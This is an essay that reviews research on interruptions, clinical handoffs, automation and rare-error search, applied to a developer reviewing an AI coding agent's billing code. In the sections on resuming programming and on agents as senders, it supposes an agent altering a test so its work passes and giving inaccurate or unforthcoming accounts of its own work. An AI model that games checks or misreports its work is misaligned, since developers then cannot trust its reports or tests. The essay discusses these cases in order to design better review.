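Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether more frequent interruptions do more harm. In *The Influence of Task Interruption on Individual Decision Making* (1999), Speier, Valacich and Vessey interrupted people either 4 or 12 times while they solved a business problem. Those interrupted 12 times took longer and made more errors. But Monk and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Monk in which people resumed the video recorder task faster when interrupted every 10 seconds than every 30.

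Speier and colleagues studied performance on a whole problem, in which the effects of interruptions can add up, while Monk timed individual returns to a task. Monk's explanation is that people who expect another interruption at any moment keep rehearsing where they are. If so, they resume quickly because they are still thinking about the first task during the second, and they presumably do the second less well as a result. A developer whose agent asks something every two minutes may likewise remember the billing function well but get little other work done.

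### Interruptions while looking for errors

None of the tasks described so far consisted of finding mistakes. Few experiments interrupt people while they proofread or review code. This is a serious gap because a developer returning to work has to do this kind of checking. The closest evidence comes from studies of people reading medical images and making decisions.

Williams and Drew, in *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* (2017), asked people to search chest scans for the small nodules that can indicate lung cancer. In half of the cases, a series of sums interrupted the search. People took longer over these cases without becoming any more accurate. Eye-tracking suggested that they lost their place, forgetting which parts of the lung they had already searched and going over some of them again. They could repeat the search because they knew what a nodule looked like and still had the scan.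 A developer who goes back over the billing code can also repeat the search, but may have forgotten what a correct refund looks like.

*The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* reports that interrupting people who were gathering information to make a choice did not change how they gathered it or, overall, make their choices worse. The results fit with people remembering some of what they knew before the interruption and combining it with what they learn afterwards. Partial memory may be enough when several pieces of information point to the same choice, but catching the billing error depends on a single rule.

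Interruptions sometimes make complex work worse. In *Do Interruptions Affect Quality of Work?* (2014), Foroughi and colleagues had people plan and write essays, and graders gave lower marks to essays interrupted at either stage. Writing an essay, like judging a program, depends on holding many parts in mind together. But the experiment did not test whether interruptions make people worse at noticing bad writing.

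### Where the 23 minutes come from

Articles about productivity often say that people need 23 minutes, or 23 minutes and 15 seconds, to refocus after an interruption. The figure comes from interviews that Gloria Mark of the University of California, Irvine, gave to Gallup in 2006 and the magazine *Fast Company* in 2008. It measures the time between leaving a piece of work and returning to it, including everything people did in the meantime.

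*No Task Left Behind?*, a 2005 field study by Mark, González and Harris, is the research behind it. Observers followed 24 analysts, software developers and managers through their working days and noted the time whenever they switched tasks. People resumed about three quarters of their interrupted work on the same day. The published average time before they did so was about 25 minutes, slightly longer than the figure in the interviews, and they worked on a little over two other things in between.

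Suppose that at 10:00 a colleague interrupts an analyst who is writing a report, and leaves at 10:05. The analyst answers email until 10:12, works on a budget until 10:25 and then reopens the report. The observers would record this as 25 minutes, but the analyst may be writing again by 10:26. In that case the resumption lag, as defined earlier, would be one minute. The observers did not measure how long people took to concentrate, so the 23-minute figure is not the time people spent trying to regain their focus.

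The figure suggests that a developer who leaves an agent running could easily be away for 25 minutes, even if the agent stops after four, because one task leads to another. It doesn't measure how long the developer then needs to check the result.

*Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) came closer to measuring recovery by recording the computer use of 27 people over two weeks. After responding to an email or instant-message alert, people spent nearly 10 minutes on the diversion, then took another 10 to 15 minutes to return to focused work on the original task. They often looked at other applications during this second period, so not all of it was mental effort. They returned sooner when the windows of the suspended task were still visible, as the theory of resumption cues predicts. Keeping the agent's window visible might therefore help a developer return sooner,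 though it might not make them more careful.

In their review *Failures Due to Interruptions or Distractions*, Couffe and Michael (2017) cite observations that people start about 40% of their interruptions at work themselves. Delegating work to an agent gives them another reason to do so.

### Working faster after an interruption

Some people finish interrupted work sooner. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke had 48 students answer a set of emails in the role of a manager, and interrupted some of them by phone or instant message. The interrupted students finished in between 20 and 21 minutes, not counting time spent on the interruptions, while the others took almost 23. The researchers found no difference in quality, but the interrupted students wrote shorter messages and reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort.

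Students in the video recorder experiment by Monk and colleagues also worked faster when they were interrupted. Between interruptions they clicked about every half-second, almost twice as fast as when they worked undisturbed. People seem to speed up to make up for lost time. Interruptions can also relieve boredom. According to Couffe and Michael, interruptions speed up simple or repetitive tasks but not complex ones, and they often affect accuracy less than time.

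These findings rule out the claim that interruptions always make work slower or worse, but they are less reassuring about checking. A manager who answers an email in three sentences instead of five may have lost nothing, because anyone can still read the answer. A developer who saves time in a review does so by reading fewer lines or trying fewer cases, and the result looks the same as a thorough review until someone notices a wrong bill. The email study contained no hidden errors for people to find, so it would not have detected this kind of loss. At 20 minutes, it was also too short to show whether people can keep up the faster pace through a working day.

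### How programmers find their way back

Programmers rarely start editing code as soon as they resume interrupted work. For *Resumption strategies for interrupted programming tasks* (2011), Parnin and Rugaber analysed 10,000 recorded sessions by 86 programmers and surveyed another 414. Programmers started editing within a minute in only 10% of sessions, and edited without first visiting other places in the code in only 7%. They looked at what they had last changed, read the task description, checked the history of the files or ran the program. They used these resumption cues to rebuild their mental context, relying on the project for much of what they would otherwise have had to remember.

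The recordings cannot show whether programmers who looked around more made fewer mistakes. A slow start may also have had other causes, such as a new task that required reading first. But the habits are still relevant to work with agents, because agents interfere with some of them. For example, programmers can look at their latest changes to remember what they were thinking, but if an agent made those changes, they show only what the agent did.

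Some programmers remind themselves where they stopped by deliberately leaving a line that will not compile, so they cannot run the program until they deal with it. An agent told to get the program working will probably delete that line. A failing test is a better reminder to leave for an agent. Before delegating, the developer could write a test that requires a $50 charge and a $50 refund to total zero. The agent can pass it without cheating only by handling refunds correctly. If it changes the test instead, the edit will appear in the list of changes. The test also records the refund rule, so the developer doesn't have to remember it through twenty minutes of other work.

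### Nurses and medication errors

The best-known evidence of serious errors outside the laboratory comes from a 2010 hospital study by Westbrook and colleagues, *Association of Interruptions With an Increased Risk and Severity of Medication Administration Errors*. In two teaching hospitals in Sydney, observers watched 98 nurses prepare and give 4,271 doses of medicine to 720 patients. Interruptions occurred during more than half of these doses. The researchers separated procedural failures, such as not checking a patient's identity, from clinical errors, such as giving the wrong drug or dose.

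Each interruption was associated with a relative increase of 12.1% in procedural failures and 12.7% in clinical errors. Both rates were already high, with about three quarters of administrations involving a procedural failure and a quarter involving a clinical error. Most errors were minor, but the estimated risk of a major error rose from 2.3% with no interruptions to 4.7% with four. Experienced nurses were no less likely to make clinical errors than less experienced ones.

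Unlike the laboratory experiments, this study involved trained people whose errors had real consequences. Many of the procedural failures were checks that nurses left out, and a developer lets the billing error through in the same way. A nurse might return to a half-prepared dose, see the right tablets in the cup and go to the bedside without looking at the wristband. The nurse has skipped a step, as the UNRAVEL students did, rather than misjudged anything, and the tablets in the cup don't show that a step is missing.

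The study cannot show how many of the errors the interruptions caused. A short-staffed ward with very sick patients is likely to have more interruptions and more errors, and the observers could not assign interruptions at random. Some interruptions also prevent errors, for example when a colleague points out that a prescription has changed.

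## Studies of patient handoffs between clinicians

The nurses in the Sydney hospitals were returning to doses they had started preparing themselves. At the end of the shift, they handed their patients to colleagues who relied on someone else's account of the work, as a developer does when an AI agent finishes a task.

### What passes at a shift change

*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an evidence review from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, adopts a definition of a handoff as the transfer of information along with authority and responsibility. Clinicians also pass on expectations, such as what might go wrong overnight and what to do about it. Any one of these can fail to transfer even when the others do.

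Information gets lost when the sender leaves it out or buries it. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, analysed a simulation with 30 hospital doctors in Geneva. Each doctor took over four patients, dealt with a nurse's phone calls about some of them and about two new patients, and then handed all six to a colleague. Three senior doctors agreed on a list of what each handoff needed to contain, though another panel would have drawn up a somewhat different one. On average, participants passed on 52% of the listed information, and even the most thorough participant passed on only 68%. Of what participants did say, 63% was not on the list. Supervisors did no better than residents (doctors in specialist training), despite having six and a half more years of experience on average.

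Responsibility gets lost when each person thinks the other has it. If a day doctor orders a blood test and the result arrives in the evening, the day doctor may assume the night doctor will read it, while the night doctor assumes the day doctor already has. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, read 74 safety reports from orthopaedic wards and found a breakdown in communication between staff in 40% of them. The most common problem was confusion about who was responsible during a handoff (22%), followed by inadequate information (17%). An agent can't take over responsibility for its work, but a developer who sees passing tests may act as though someone else had already checked it.

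Clinicians often don't state their expectations when they hand off a patient. In Geneva, 54% of handoffs included nothing about what might happen next. Similarly, if the developer in the billing example never writes down the refund rule, it is an unstated expectation.

### What senders think they have passed on

A clinician who leaves something out of a handoff usually doesn't notice. Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, studied first-year residents on the children's wards at the University of Chicago. After a handoff, they asked the outgoing doctor to predict what the incoming doctor would name as the most important information about each patient, and why. They then asked the incoming doctor to name that information and give the reasons.

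Doctors handing off 72 patients failed to convey the most important piece of information 60% of the time, although they believed they had. The two doctors in each handoff also disagreed about the reasons for 60% of the items, such as why a patient was taking a particular drug. Both still rated the handoffs highly. Conditions were better than in many hospitals. According to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), the doctors talked in a room set aside for handoffs, with more experienced colleagues supervising. They could also consult the written handoff notes during the interviews.

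Chang and colleagues attribute the failures to speakers' general habit of overestimating how clear they have been, since they already know what they mean. But their measure is strict enough to count a failure even when the receiver heard an item and thought something else mattered more. The 60% therefore includes disagreements about priorities as well as information the receiver never got.

Advice about what to do if something happened got through 69% of the time and items on a to-do list 65%, compared with 38% for plain facts about the patient. A developer who delegates to an agent is also handing over information. The instruction "take account of refunds" resembles a plain fact, while "if a charge is refunded in full, the member owes nothing for it" tells the agent what to do. Agents may not benefit from the second wording as much as doctors do, but it leaves less room for the billing error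 and takes only one sentence.

The high ratings are a reason for caution in designing the messages that agents send when they finish, because a developer may call such a message clear and helpful and still have missed the most important thing in it.

### I-PASS

A group of North American paediatricians developed I-PASS, a handoff structure whose letters stand for five items. The table's middle column follows AHRQ's *Tool* for clinical teams. The example patient is a boy with sickle cell disease, in which misshapen red blood cells block small blood vessels. The first two entries in the last column condense a teaching example from Washington State University (2025), and the others are invented to complete it.

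| Item | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Stable, unstable or a "watcher" | "He's a watcher." |
| Patient summary | Why the patient is here, what has happened, the treatment | "He's 13, with sickle cell disease, and came in two days ago with leg pain. Now he has a fever, low oxygen and a new patch on his right lung. He's on antibiotics and morphine. A stroke at age four left his right leg weak." |
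| Action list | What to do, when, and who does it | "Check his breathing every two hours. Look up his blood culture at ten." |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What might happen and what to do then | "If he needs more oxygen, call the blood specialist. If he has any new weakness, call the stroke team." |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver summarises, asks questions and restates the main actions | "So he's a watcher with a lung problem. I check his breathing every two hours, and if his right leg is weak I call the stroke team?" |

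After hearing the receiver's restatement, the sender can explain that the right leg has been weak for nine years and that only new weakness matters. The receiver had heard every word, so repeating the instructions or just replying "OK" would not have corrected the misunderstanding. A restatement works because it shows the sender what the receiver understood while the sender can still correct it. Pilots and soldiers read back important instructions for the same reason.

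I-PASS puts severity first so that the receiver knows how closely to attend to the rest. Williams, Chien and Ribeira, who adapted I-PASS for emergency departments, define the severity label "watcher" as a patient who any clinician feels may be at risk of getting worse. Doctors don't naturally start with severity. In Geneva, 97% of the handoffs opened with the patient summary, and about half ended with the severity.

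Doctors don't naturally restate what they hear, either. All 30 in Geneva asked questions, but only one summarised a case back to the sender, and did so for a single patient. Training doesn't always change this. Soares, Rodrigues and Carmona (2023), in *Implementation of a standardized handoff system (I-PASS)*, recorded handoffs on a Brazilian children's ward before and after a day of online training. To-do lists rose from 31% to 81% of patients and contingency plans from 16% to 73%, but restatements, already rare, became rarer. Soares and colleagues believe that the doctors thought repeating what they had just heard was a waste of time.

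When a developer delegates work, the agent is the receiver, and its plan serves as the restatement. A plan that reads "Handle refunds and cancellations by status" is like answering "OK", because it repeats the request without showing how the agent interpreted it. A plan that read "skip refunded and cancelled entries" would expose the misunderstanding while the rule was fresh in the developer's mind and before any code was written. At the final return, the developer becomes the receiver and can click "accept" without restating anything.

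### The study of nine children's hospitals

The main evidence that I-PASS prevents harm comes from Starmer and the I-PASS Study Group (2014), who introduced it at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. They counted errors at each hospital for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and then counted again for six months at the same time of year as the first count. Besides the five items, the programme included workshops, practice sessions, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign.

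The study covered 10,740 admissions. A research nurse at each hospital searched patient records, incident reports and daily surveys of residents for errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it happened before or after the change. An adverse event is harm caused by medical care, and it counts as preventable if an error caused it.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
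|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 (no significant change) |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 (no significant change) |

Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%. Handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

A comparison of this kind cannot separate the programme's effect from that of anything else that changed in the meantime. The hospitals might have hired more staff or improved their computer systems, and people who know that someone is counting their errors may take more care. The nurses who looked for the errors also knew which period they were in. Some results do suggest that the programme helped. Harm that better communication could not have prevented stayed about the same, but it should have fallen too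 if the hospitals had simply started treating healthier patients or recording less. The hospitals also started at different times, so a single outside event is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Results varied between hospitals. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine, and at one they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though that rise could be due to chance. Two hospitals that started with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions, far more than the others, account for about two thirds of the overall reduction. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, and Starmer could not explain why errors did not clearly fall at three of them.

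### Better handoffs without better outcomes

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, extended the programme to 32 hospitals, including adult wards, with 18 months of outside coaching. Good restatements by the receiver rose from 31% to 83% of observed handoffs, so the Brazilian result is not inevitable. Harm that residents blamed on poor handoffs fell by 47%, but those residents had just been trained and may have become less inclined to blame handoffs. Several of the researchers also own shares in a company that teaches I-PASS, although they designed the study before the company existed and left the analysis to statisticians with no stake in it.

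Other groups found better handoffs but no measurable benefit to patients. Parent, LaGrone and Albirair (2018), in *Effect of standardized handoff curriculum on improved clinician preparedness*, ran a trial in eight intensive care units that switched to the new method one after another, in random order. Staff felt better prepared for their shifts, but patients spent as long in intensive care and on ventilators as before. A trial with the same design in six children's intensive care units in Argentina found 60.4 preventable adverse events per 1,000 days in hospital under both the old and new methods. The margin of error runs from a 26% fall to a 34% rise, so a modest benefit is possible, but the 30% reduction reported in 2014 is unlikely.

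Stenquist and colleagues adapted I-PASS for the orthopaedic wards whose safety reports they had read. Eighteen months later, eight of nine elements of the written handoffs had improved, but readmissions, infections and blood clots had not changed. The study may have been too small to detect a difference in these outcomes, which also depend on many things other than handoffs. The researchers also note that their method could show whether a handoff contained each element, but not whether the contents were accurate. This limit matters even more for handoffs from AI agents.

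AHRQ concludes with moderate certainty that I-PASS probably reduces harm, although the evidence of clinical benefit comes almost entirely from the method's developers and neither of the two randomised trials found a significant effect. Part of its reasoning is that the trials mostly used blunt measures. If a doctor forgets to pass on an allergy, a research nurse would find the error in the records, but the patient's length of stay may not change.

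In *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues (2025) asked hospital doctors in Atlanta about a written handoff form based on I-PASS. In an earlier survey, 79% had been satisfied with handoffs during the pilot, yet they used the form only 45% of the time and abandoned it when the pilot ended. They disliked writing up stable patients in full and suspected that the night staff never read the forms. A night doctor covering a hundred patients wanted to know which ones to see. The doctors preferred a short chat message about the patients who worried them, partly because the recipient could reply.

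Someone returning to several finished agents also needs to know where to look first. They can't tell from ten equally detailed reports, but they could if one were labelled a "watcher". The label depends on the sender's judgement, though. On the orthopaedic wards, doctors called 1.6% of patients watchers, which Stenquist and colleagues thought was probably too few, and an agent that had misread a rule without noticing would have no reason to flag its own work.

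### Handoffs during surgery

If handoffs lose so much information, patients who go through one should have worse outcomes. Researchers can check this in anaesthesia, where one anaesthetist may take over from another during a long operation while the patient is unconscious. According to Lawson Health Research Institute's *Handover of anesthesia care associated with adverse patient outcomes*, doctors had assumed that these handovers did not affect patients. In Ontario, the handovers grew more common every year, reaching 2.9% of major operations in 2015.

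*Association Between Handover of Anesthesia Care and Adverse Postoperative Outcomes* (Jones, Cherry and colleagues, 2018) examined the records of 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario. It compared operations in which the first anaesthetist handed over to a colleague and did not return with those in which the same anaesthetist stayed throughout, and counted patients who died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days. Meersch and colleagues (2022) then ran HandiCAP, a trial with 1,817 seriously ill patients at 12 German hospitals. The trial randomly assigned whether each patient's anaesthetist would hand over to a colleague, and measured similar outcomes.

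| | Jones and colleagues | HandiCAP |
|---|---|---|
| What decided whether there was a handoff | Ordinary hospital practice | Chance |
| Bad outcome with a handoff | 44% | 30% |
| Bad outcome without a handoff | 29% | 33% |
| Estimated effect of the handoff | About 7 percentage points worse | 2.5 points better (margin of error: 6.8 better to 1.9 worse) |

The Ontario groups differed by 15 percentage points, but this includes the effect of differences between the patients and their operations. After the researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, there was one additional bad outcome for every 15 patients handed over, according to a summary from IHPI (2018), a health policy institute at the University of Michigan. That is about 7 percentage points, so the measured differences accounted for more than half of the original gap.

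Unmeasured differences may explain much of the rest. Suppose surgeons expect an operation to take three hours, but the patient bleeds heavily and it takes six. The anaesthetist's shift ends in the fifth hour and a colleague takes over. The records then contain a handoff and a complication, although the complication came before the handoff. Adjusting for the patient's age and illness does not remove this problem, because the trouble began during the operation. HandiCAP avoided it by assigning handoffs at random, and the effect in Ontario lies well outside that trial's margin of error. Other records also cast doubt on the Ontario effect. Terekhov and colleagues (2016) found no link between the number of handoffs and deaths or serious complications in 140,754 anaesthetics.

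The HandiCAP trial is better evidence than the Ontario records on whether changing the person in charge is dangerous in itself, and it suggests that a competent colleague with a proper briefing can take over safely. It doesn't prove that every handoff is harmless. Its anaesthetists knew that researchers were following the results and may have briefed each other more carefully than usual. The Ontario records would also have included hurried handoffs late in the evening, which are harder than a planned change of staff at a quiet moment.

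An anaesthetist taking over a patient has advantages over a developer returning to an AI agent's work. The monitors show the patient's current condition, and the anaesthetist stays and watches, so they have time to notice what the briefing left out. A developer may accept the code a minute after returning and never look at it again.

Records of agents at work are easy to misread in the same way as the Ontario figures. Difficult jobs produce more errors and longer runs, and longer runs give people more time to step away. A company could therefore find that users who stepped away accepted more faulty code, even if their absence made no difference.

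### What a newcomer notices

One reason handoffs might do no harm on balance is that they also catch errors. *Critical Incidents Associated With Intraoperative Exchanges of Anesthesia Personnel* (Cooper et al., 1982) examined 96 incidents in which one anaesthetist had relieved another. The change of staff led to the discovery of an error or its cause in 28 of them and contributed to an error in 10.

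The 28 cases show that a newcomer can see what the first person overlooked, but the counts do not mean that relief prevents nearly three times as many errors as it causes. Cooper and colleagues collected the incidents by asking anaesthetists to describe them, and people may remember catching a colleague's mistake more readily than making their own. Errors that both anaesthetists missed could not appear in the list.

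The first anaesthetist may have settled on an explanation early and fitted each later reading to it. If blood pressure drifts down over two hours, no single reading looks alarming to someone who has watched them all. An anaesthetist taking over sees a low number and checks the drips and dials for a cause. They also have a duty to check, because they are now responsible for what happens next.

A developer who comes back to an agent's work is only partly a newcomer. They did not decide to skip refunds, so they have no stake in that decision and might question it, but their familiarity with the project may still mislead them. A colleague who had never seen the project might well ask what happens to refunds, but would not know a rule specific to this club unless somebody had written it down.

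When each of them reads the agent's summary could matter. If they read "skips refunded and cancelled entries" first, they are likely to check whether the code does that, and it does. If they first work out from the original request what should happen to a refund, they can compare the code with their own answer. Cooper's study doesn't show which order works better, because the anaesthetists had both a briefing and a patient in front of them. Working out the answer first at least keeps some of the newcomer's advantage.

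### Where the 80% comes from

Articles on handoffs often open with the claim that handoffs cause 80% of serious medical errors. The usual source is an estimate by the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, that 80% of serious errors *involve* miscommunication between caregivers when patients are transferred. The wording has since changed. Huber and colleagues say in the same article both that miscommunication of any kind accounts for up to 80% of preventable errors and that ineffective handoffs are responsible for 80% of serious ones.

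Clinicians can miscommunicate without handing over a patient, as when a surgeon misreads a nurse's note. A poor handoff can also contribute to an error without being the cause of it, as when a night doctor isn't told about an allergy and then also ignores the warning on the chart.

Figures with a clearer origin are lower, and they cover communication in general rather than handoffs alone. Starmer cites Joint Commission data in which communication failures contributed to about two thirds of "sentinel events", the most serious incidents that hospitals report to the commission. According to AHRQ, communication failures played at least some part in 30% of American malpractice claims. Neither group represents all errors, since hospitals choose which incidents to report and most patients who suffer an error never sue.

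The nine-hospital study is also hard to reconcile with the 80% claim, because about half of the errors it found before the programme were medication errors, and these barely changed when handoffs improved. Handoffs are important even without the 80% figure, which is not a sound basis for estimating how many of an agent's errors come from poor communication with its user.

### Handoff notes written by AI

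Hartman and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, built a system that uses a language model to draft the note clinicians pass on when a patient moves from the emergency department to a ward. Its notes scored higher than doctors' notes on automatic measures that compare a note's wording with the patient's records. But emergency doctors who compared a sample of the notes preferred the human ones, rating them 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and the AI notes 4.0. They judged none of the errors in the AI notes to be a critical risk to a patient.

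Two other studies counted errors. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Christopher Williams and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to summarise 100 emergency visits. A third of the summaries had no errors, 42% contained something that was not in the records and 47% left out something clinically relevant. Their later study, *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), compared AI and doctors' summaries of 100 hospital stays. Reviewers were not told which was which. The AI summaries averaged 2.9 errors each and the doctors' 1.8, but reviewers rated the two about equally for overall quality.

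All of these models are now very old, and current ones probably make fewer errors. The human figure shows that doctors' summaries are imperfect too. The more lasting finding is that overall quality ratings were nearly the same despite a difference of about one error per summary. The reviewers could also check each summary against the full record, whereas a doctor who receives only the summary cannot see what it omits.

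In these tests the model summarised what people had done, whereas an agent that reports on its own run describes its own decisions. Its reader may be its user or, increasingly, another agent that will continue the job.

### When the sender is an agent

A doctor who finds a gap in a handoff at night may have to wake a colleague to fill it. A developer can question the agent at any hour, as often as they like and without embarrassment, and can ask it to point to the lines that support each answer. The trace also preserves far more of the work than a doctor could remember of a shift. A developer who asks can therefore recover much of the kind of information that clinicians lose for good in handoffs.

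To ask a useful question, a person needs some idea of what might be wrong. "Did you handle refunds?" is likely to get the true answer "yes, refunded entries are skipped". "What does a member owe after a $50 charge and a $50 refund?" is a much better question, but a person has to remember the refund rule to think of it. The doctors in Geneva also all asked questions, but doing so did not lead them to check their overall understanding by restating it.

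The agent's answer may also be wrong. A doctor can misremember a shift or gloss over a mistake, but the next doctor examines the patient and has a fair chance of noticing. An agent may describe what it intended to write instead of what it wrote, or report a check that would not have exposed the error. If it misunderstood the refund rule while coding, it will probably repeat the misunderstanding when it explains the code, so the explanation will match the code even though both are wrong. The tests of the Codex review tool also suggested that an agent that is available for questions is not necessarily forthcoming.

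The developer can borrow the last step of I-PASS and restate the result in terms of the goal: "So a member whose charge was refunded in full now owes nothing." This gives the agent a specific claim to compare with the code, and it may reply that the function returns $50. But it may also agree when the code does something else, because it can be wrong about its own work. A doctor's restatement is useful because the sender knows the patient and wants to correct any mistakes. Writing the sentence as a test and running it is safer, since the result depends on the function and not on the agent's account of it.

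## Experiments on taking back control from automated systems

Pilots, plant operators and drivers of partly automated cars take work back from a machine, rather than from another person as in a hospital handoff. Like a developer returning to an agent, they had their attention elsewhere while the machine did the work. Researchers describe people in this position as "out of the loop", meaning they no longer control the process directly.

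Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, list the usual consequences when automation takes people out of the loop: they fail to notice changes, trust the machine too much, lose situation awareness and forget how to do the job by hand. They also describe the role of "passive information processor", who watches what another controller does and accepts or rejects it. A developer has much the same role at the final return, and Kaber and Endsley consider people ill-suited to it.

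### Slower decisions after a failure

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people navigation problems to solve with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to reach a decision. They compared five ways of dividing the work, each with a rough equivalent in coding.

| Division of the work | Rough equivalent in coding |
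|---|---|
| The person decides and acts | Writing the code by hand |
| The program suggests, and the person decides and acts | Asking a chatbot for advice |
| The program decides, and acts if the person agrees | Answering permission prompts |
| The program decides and acts unless the person objects | Watching an agent and stopping it if necessary |
| The program decides and acts alone | Delegating the job and leaving |

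Then the program failed and people had to decide for themselves. Those who had relied on heavy automation took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness. People who had kept some control lost less situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was a shift from active to passive processing. To choose a route, a person has to compare the options, but they can watch a program choose one without comparing anything. Similarly, a developer who leaves refunds to the agent never has to think through the ways of handling them.

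The experiment measured how quickly people made decisions when they knew the program had stopped helping. It didn't test whether they would notice a bad decision by a program that still seemed to be working, which is what the developer has to do.

Kaber and Endsley later compared ten levels of automation in a task where 30 students had to clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. While the automation worked, students cleared the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer carried it out, and fewer when they worked out the strategy with the computer. They overlooked the most boxes when they had no automation.

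### The dispute over heavy automation

Researchers often sum up such findings as the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails. The main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, in which the harm was most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing actions, as AI agents routinely do.

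Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the lumberjack effect among expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full nuclear plant simulator and did not find it, as they report in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation) that weaknesses in the simulation and the measures limit what the study can show. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone can use such data to predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system.

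Balfe and colleagues also studied a complex control task in *Impact of Automation*. People reported less workload as automation increased, even during disruptions, and their performance varied least at the highest level of automation.

Developers are more like the expert operators than like students clearing boxes, so the lumberjack effect may be weaker for them than the meta-analysis suggests. But plant operators stay in the control room, where instruments show them the state of the plant, so the studies of complex work don't show that an expert who leaves the room and comes back will recover equally well.

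### Taking back the wheel

Cars provide far more data. With Level 2 automation, the driver must watch the road the whole time. With Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over, which is more like working with an agent.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. On average, drivers took 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after a request to take over or a hazard on the road. The averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

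| Difference between conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Looking at something without holding it | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Having more time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| Getting a sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster (few studies) |

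Much of the 1.33-second delay associated with a hand-held device may come from moving the hands. In other work, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers needed more time to get their arms into position than to notice the signal and think about it. Mentally demanding activities had no clear effect on takeover time. The delay is therefore a poor guide to how much context people lose when they turn to something else.

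Drivers who had more time also used more of it, for example to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position. Zhang and colleagues conclude that engineers should not necessarily aim for fast takeovers. Some studies found that people under time pressure responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering too hard. *Examining the Effects of Emotional Valence and Arousal on Takeover Performance* (2020) cites several experiments in which the type of non-driving task affected how well drivers took over but not how soon. A researcher who measured only takeover time would have missed this effect, just as one who measures only the resumption lag can miss a careless review.

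Better situation awareness does not always lead to a better takeover. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reviews research in which drivers who were more aware of their surroundings put their hands back on the wheel sooner, but did not always take over sooner in complex situations or drive more safely afterward. Mental load and spare mental capacity seemed to matter more. If the same is true of developers, a good summary of the agent's work may not help much when they read it while still thinking about another problem.

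The averages in the meta-analysis leave out cases where the driver never reacted, which are the most likely to end in a crash. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

### Relying on a machine that is usually right

Complacency, in this research, means trusting automation to work flawlessly and therefore monitoring it too little. Kaber and Endsley note that it usually develops with highly reliable systems. Their examples include a Northwest Airlines jet that crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the wing flaps for take-off. The warning system they relied on did not work, and they did not check the flaps themselves. A developer can make the same mistake by relying on passing tests when none of them covers refunds.

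Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum": the more autonomous and reliable a system is, the less its operators know about what is happening and the less able they are to take over.

People can reasonably check a machine less often as it proves reliable, because each check is less likely to find an error. But they may cut back too far, or on the wrong tasks. A developer who has accepted fifty good functions from an agent has learned something about it, but perhaps nothing about how it handles an unusual accounting rule.

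### Missing errors because they are rare

People who do look are also more likely to miss something rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes a well-known experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Targets can be even rarer in real searches. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) puts the number of cancers at three or four for every thousand women screened in North America. Researchers have found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

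People seem to miss rare targets because they want more evidence before saying that they have found one. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large change in how much evidence people wanted, but no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from the background. A developer who expects no errors may therefore read past a line that skips refunded entries, even though the same developer might stop at it if they expected errors.

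People may also give up the search sooner or stop concentrating. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of the images contained a target. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to wandering attention.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 pieces of work from each of two agents, and misses errors at the rates that Wolfe and colleagues found.

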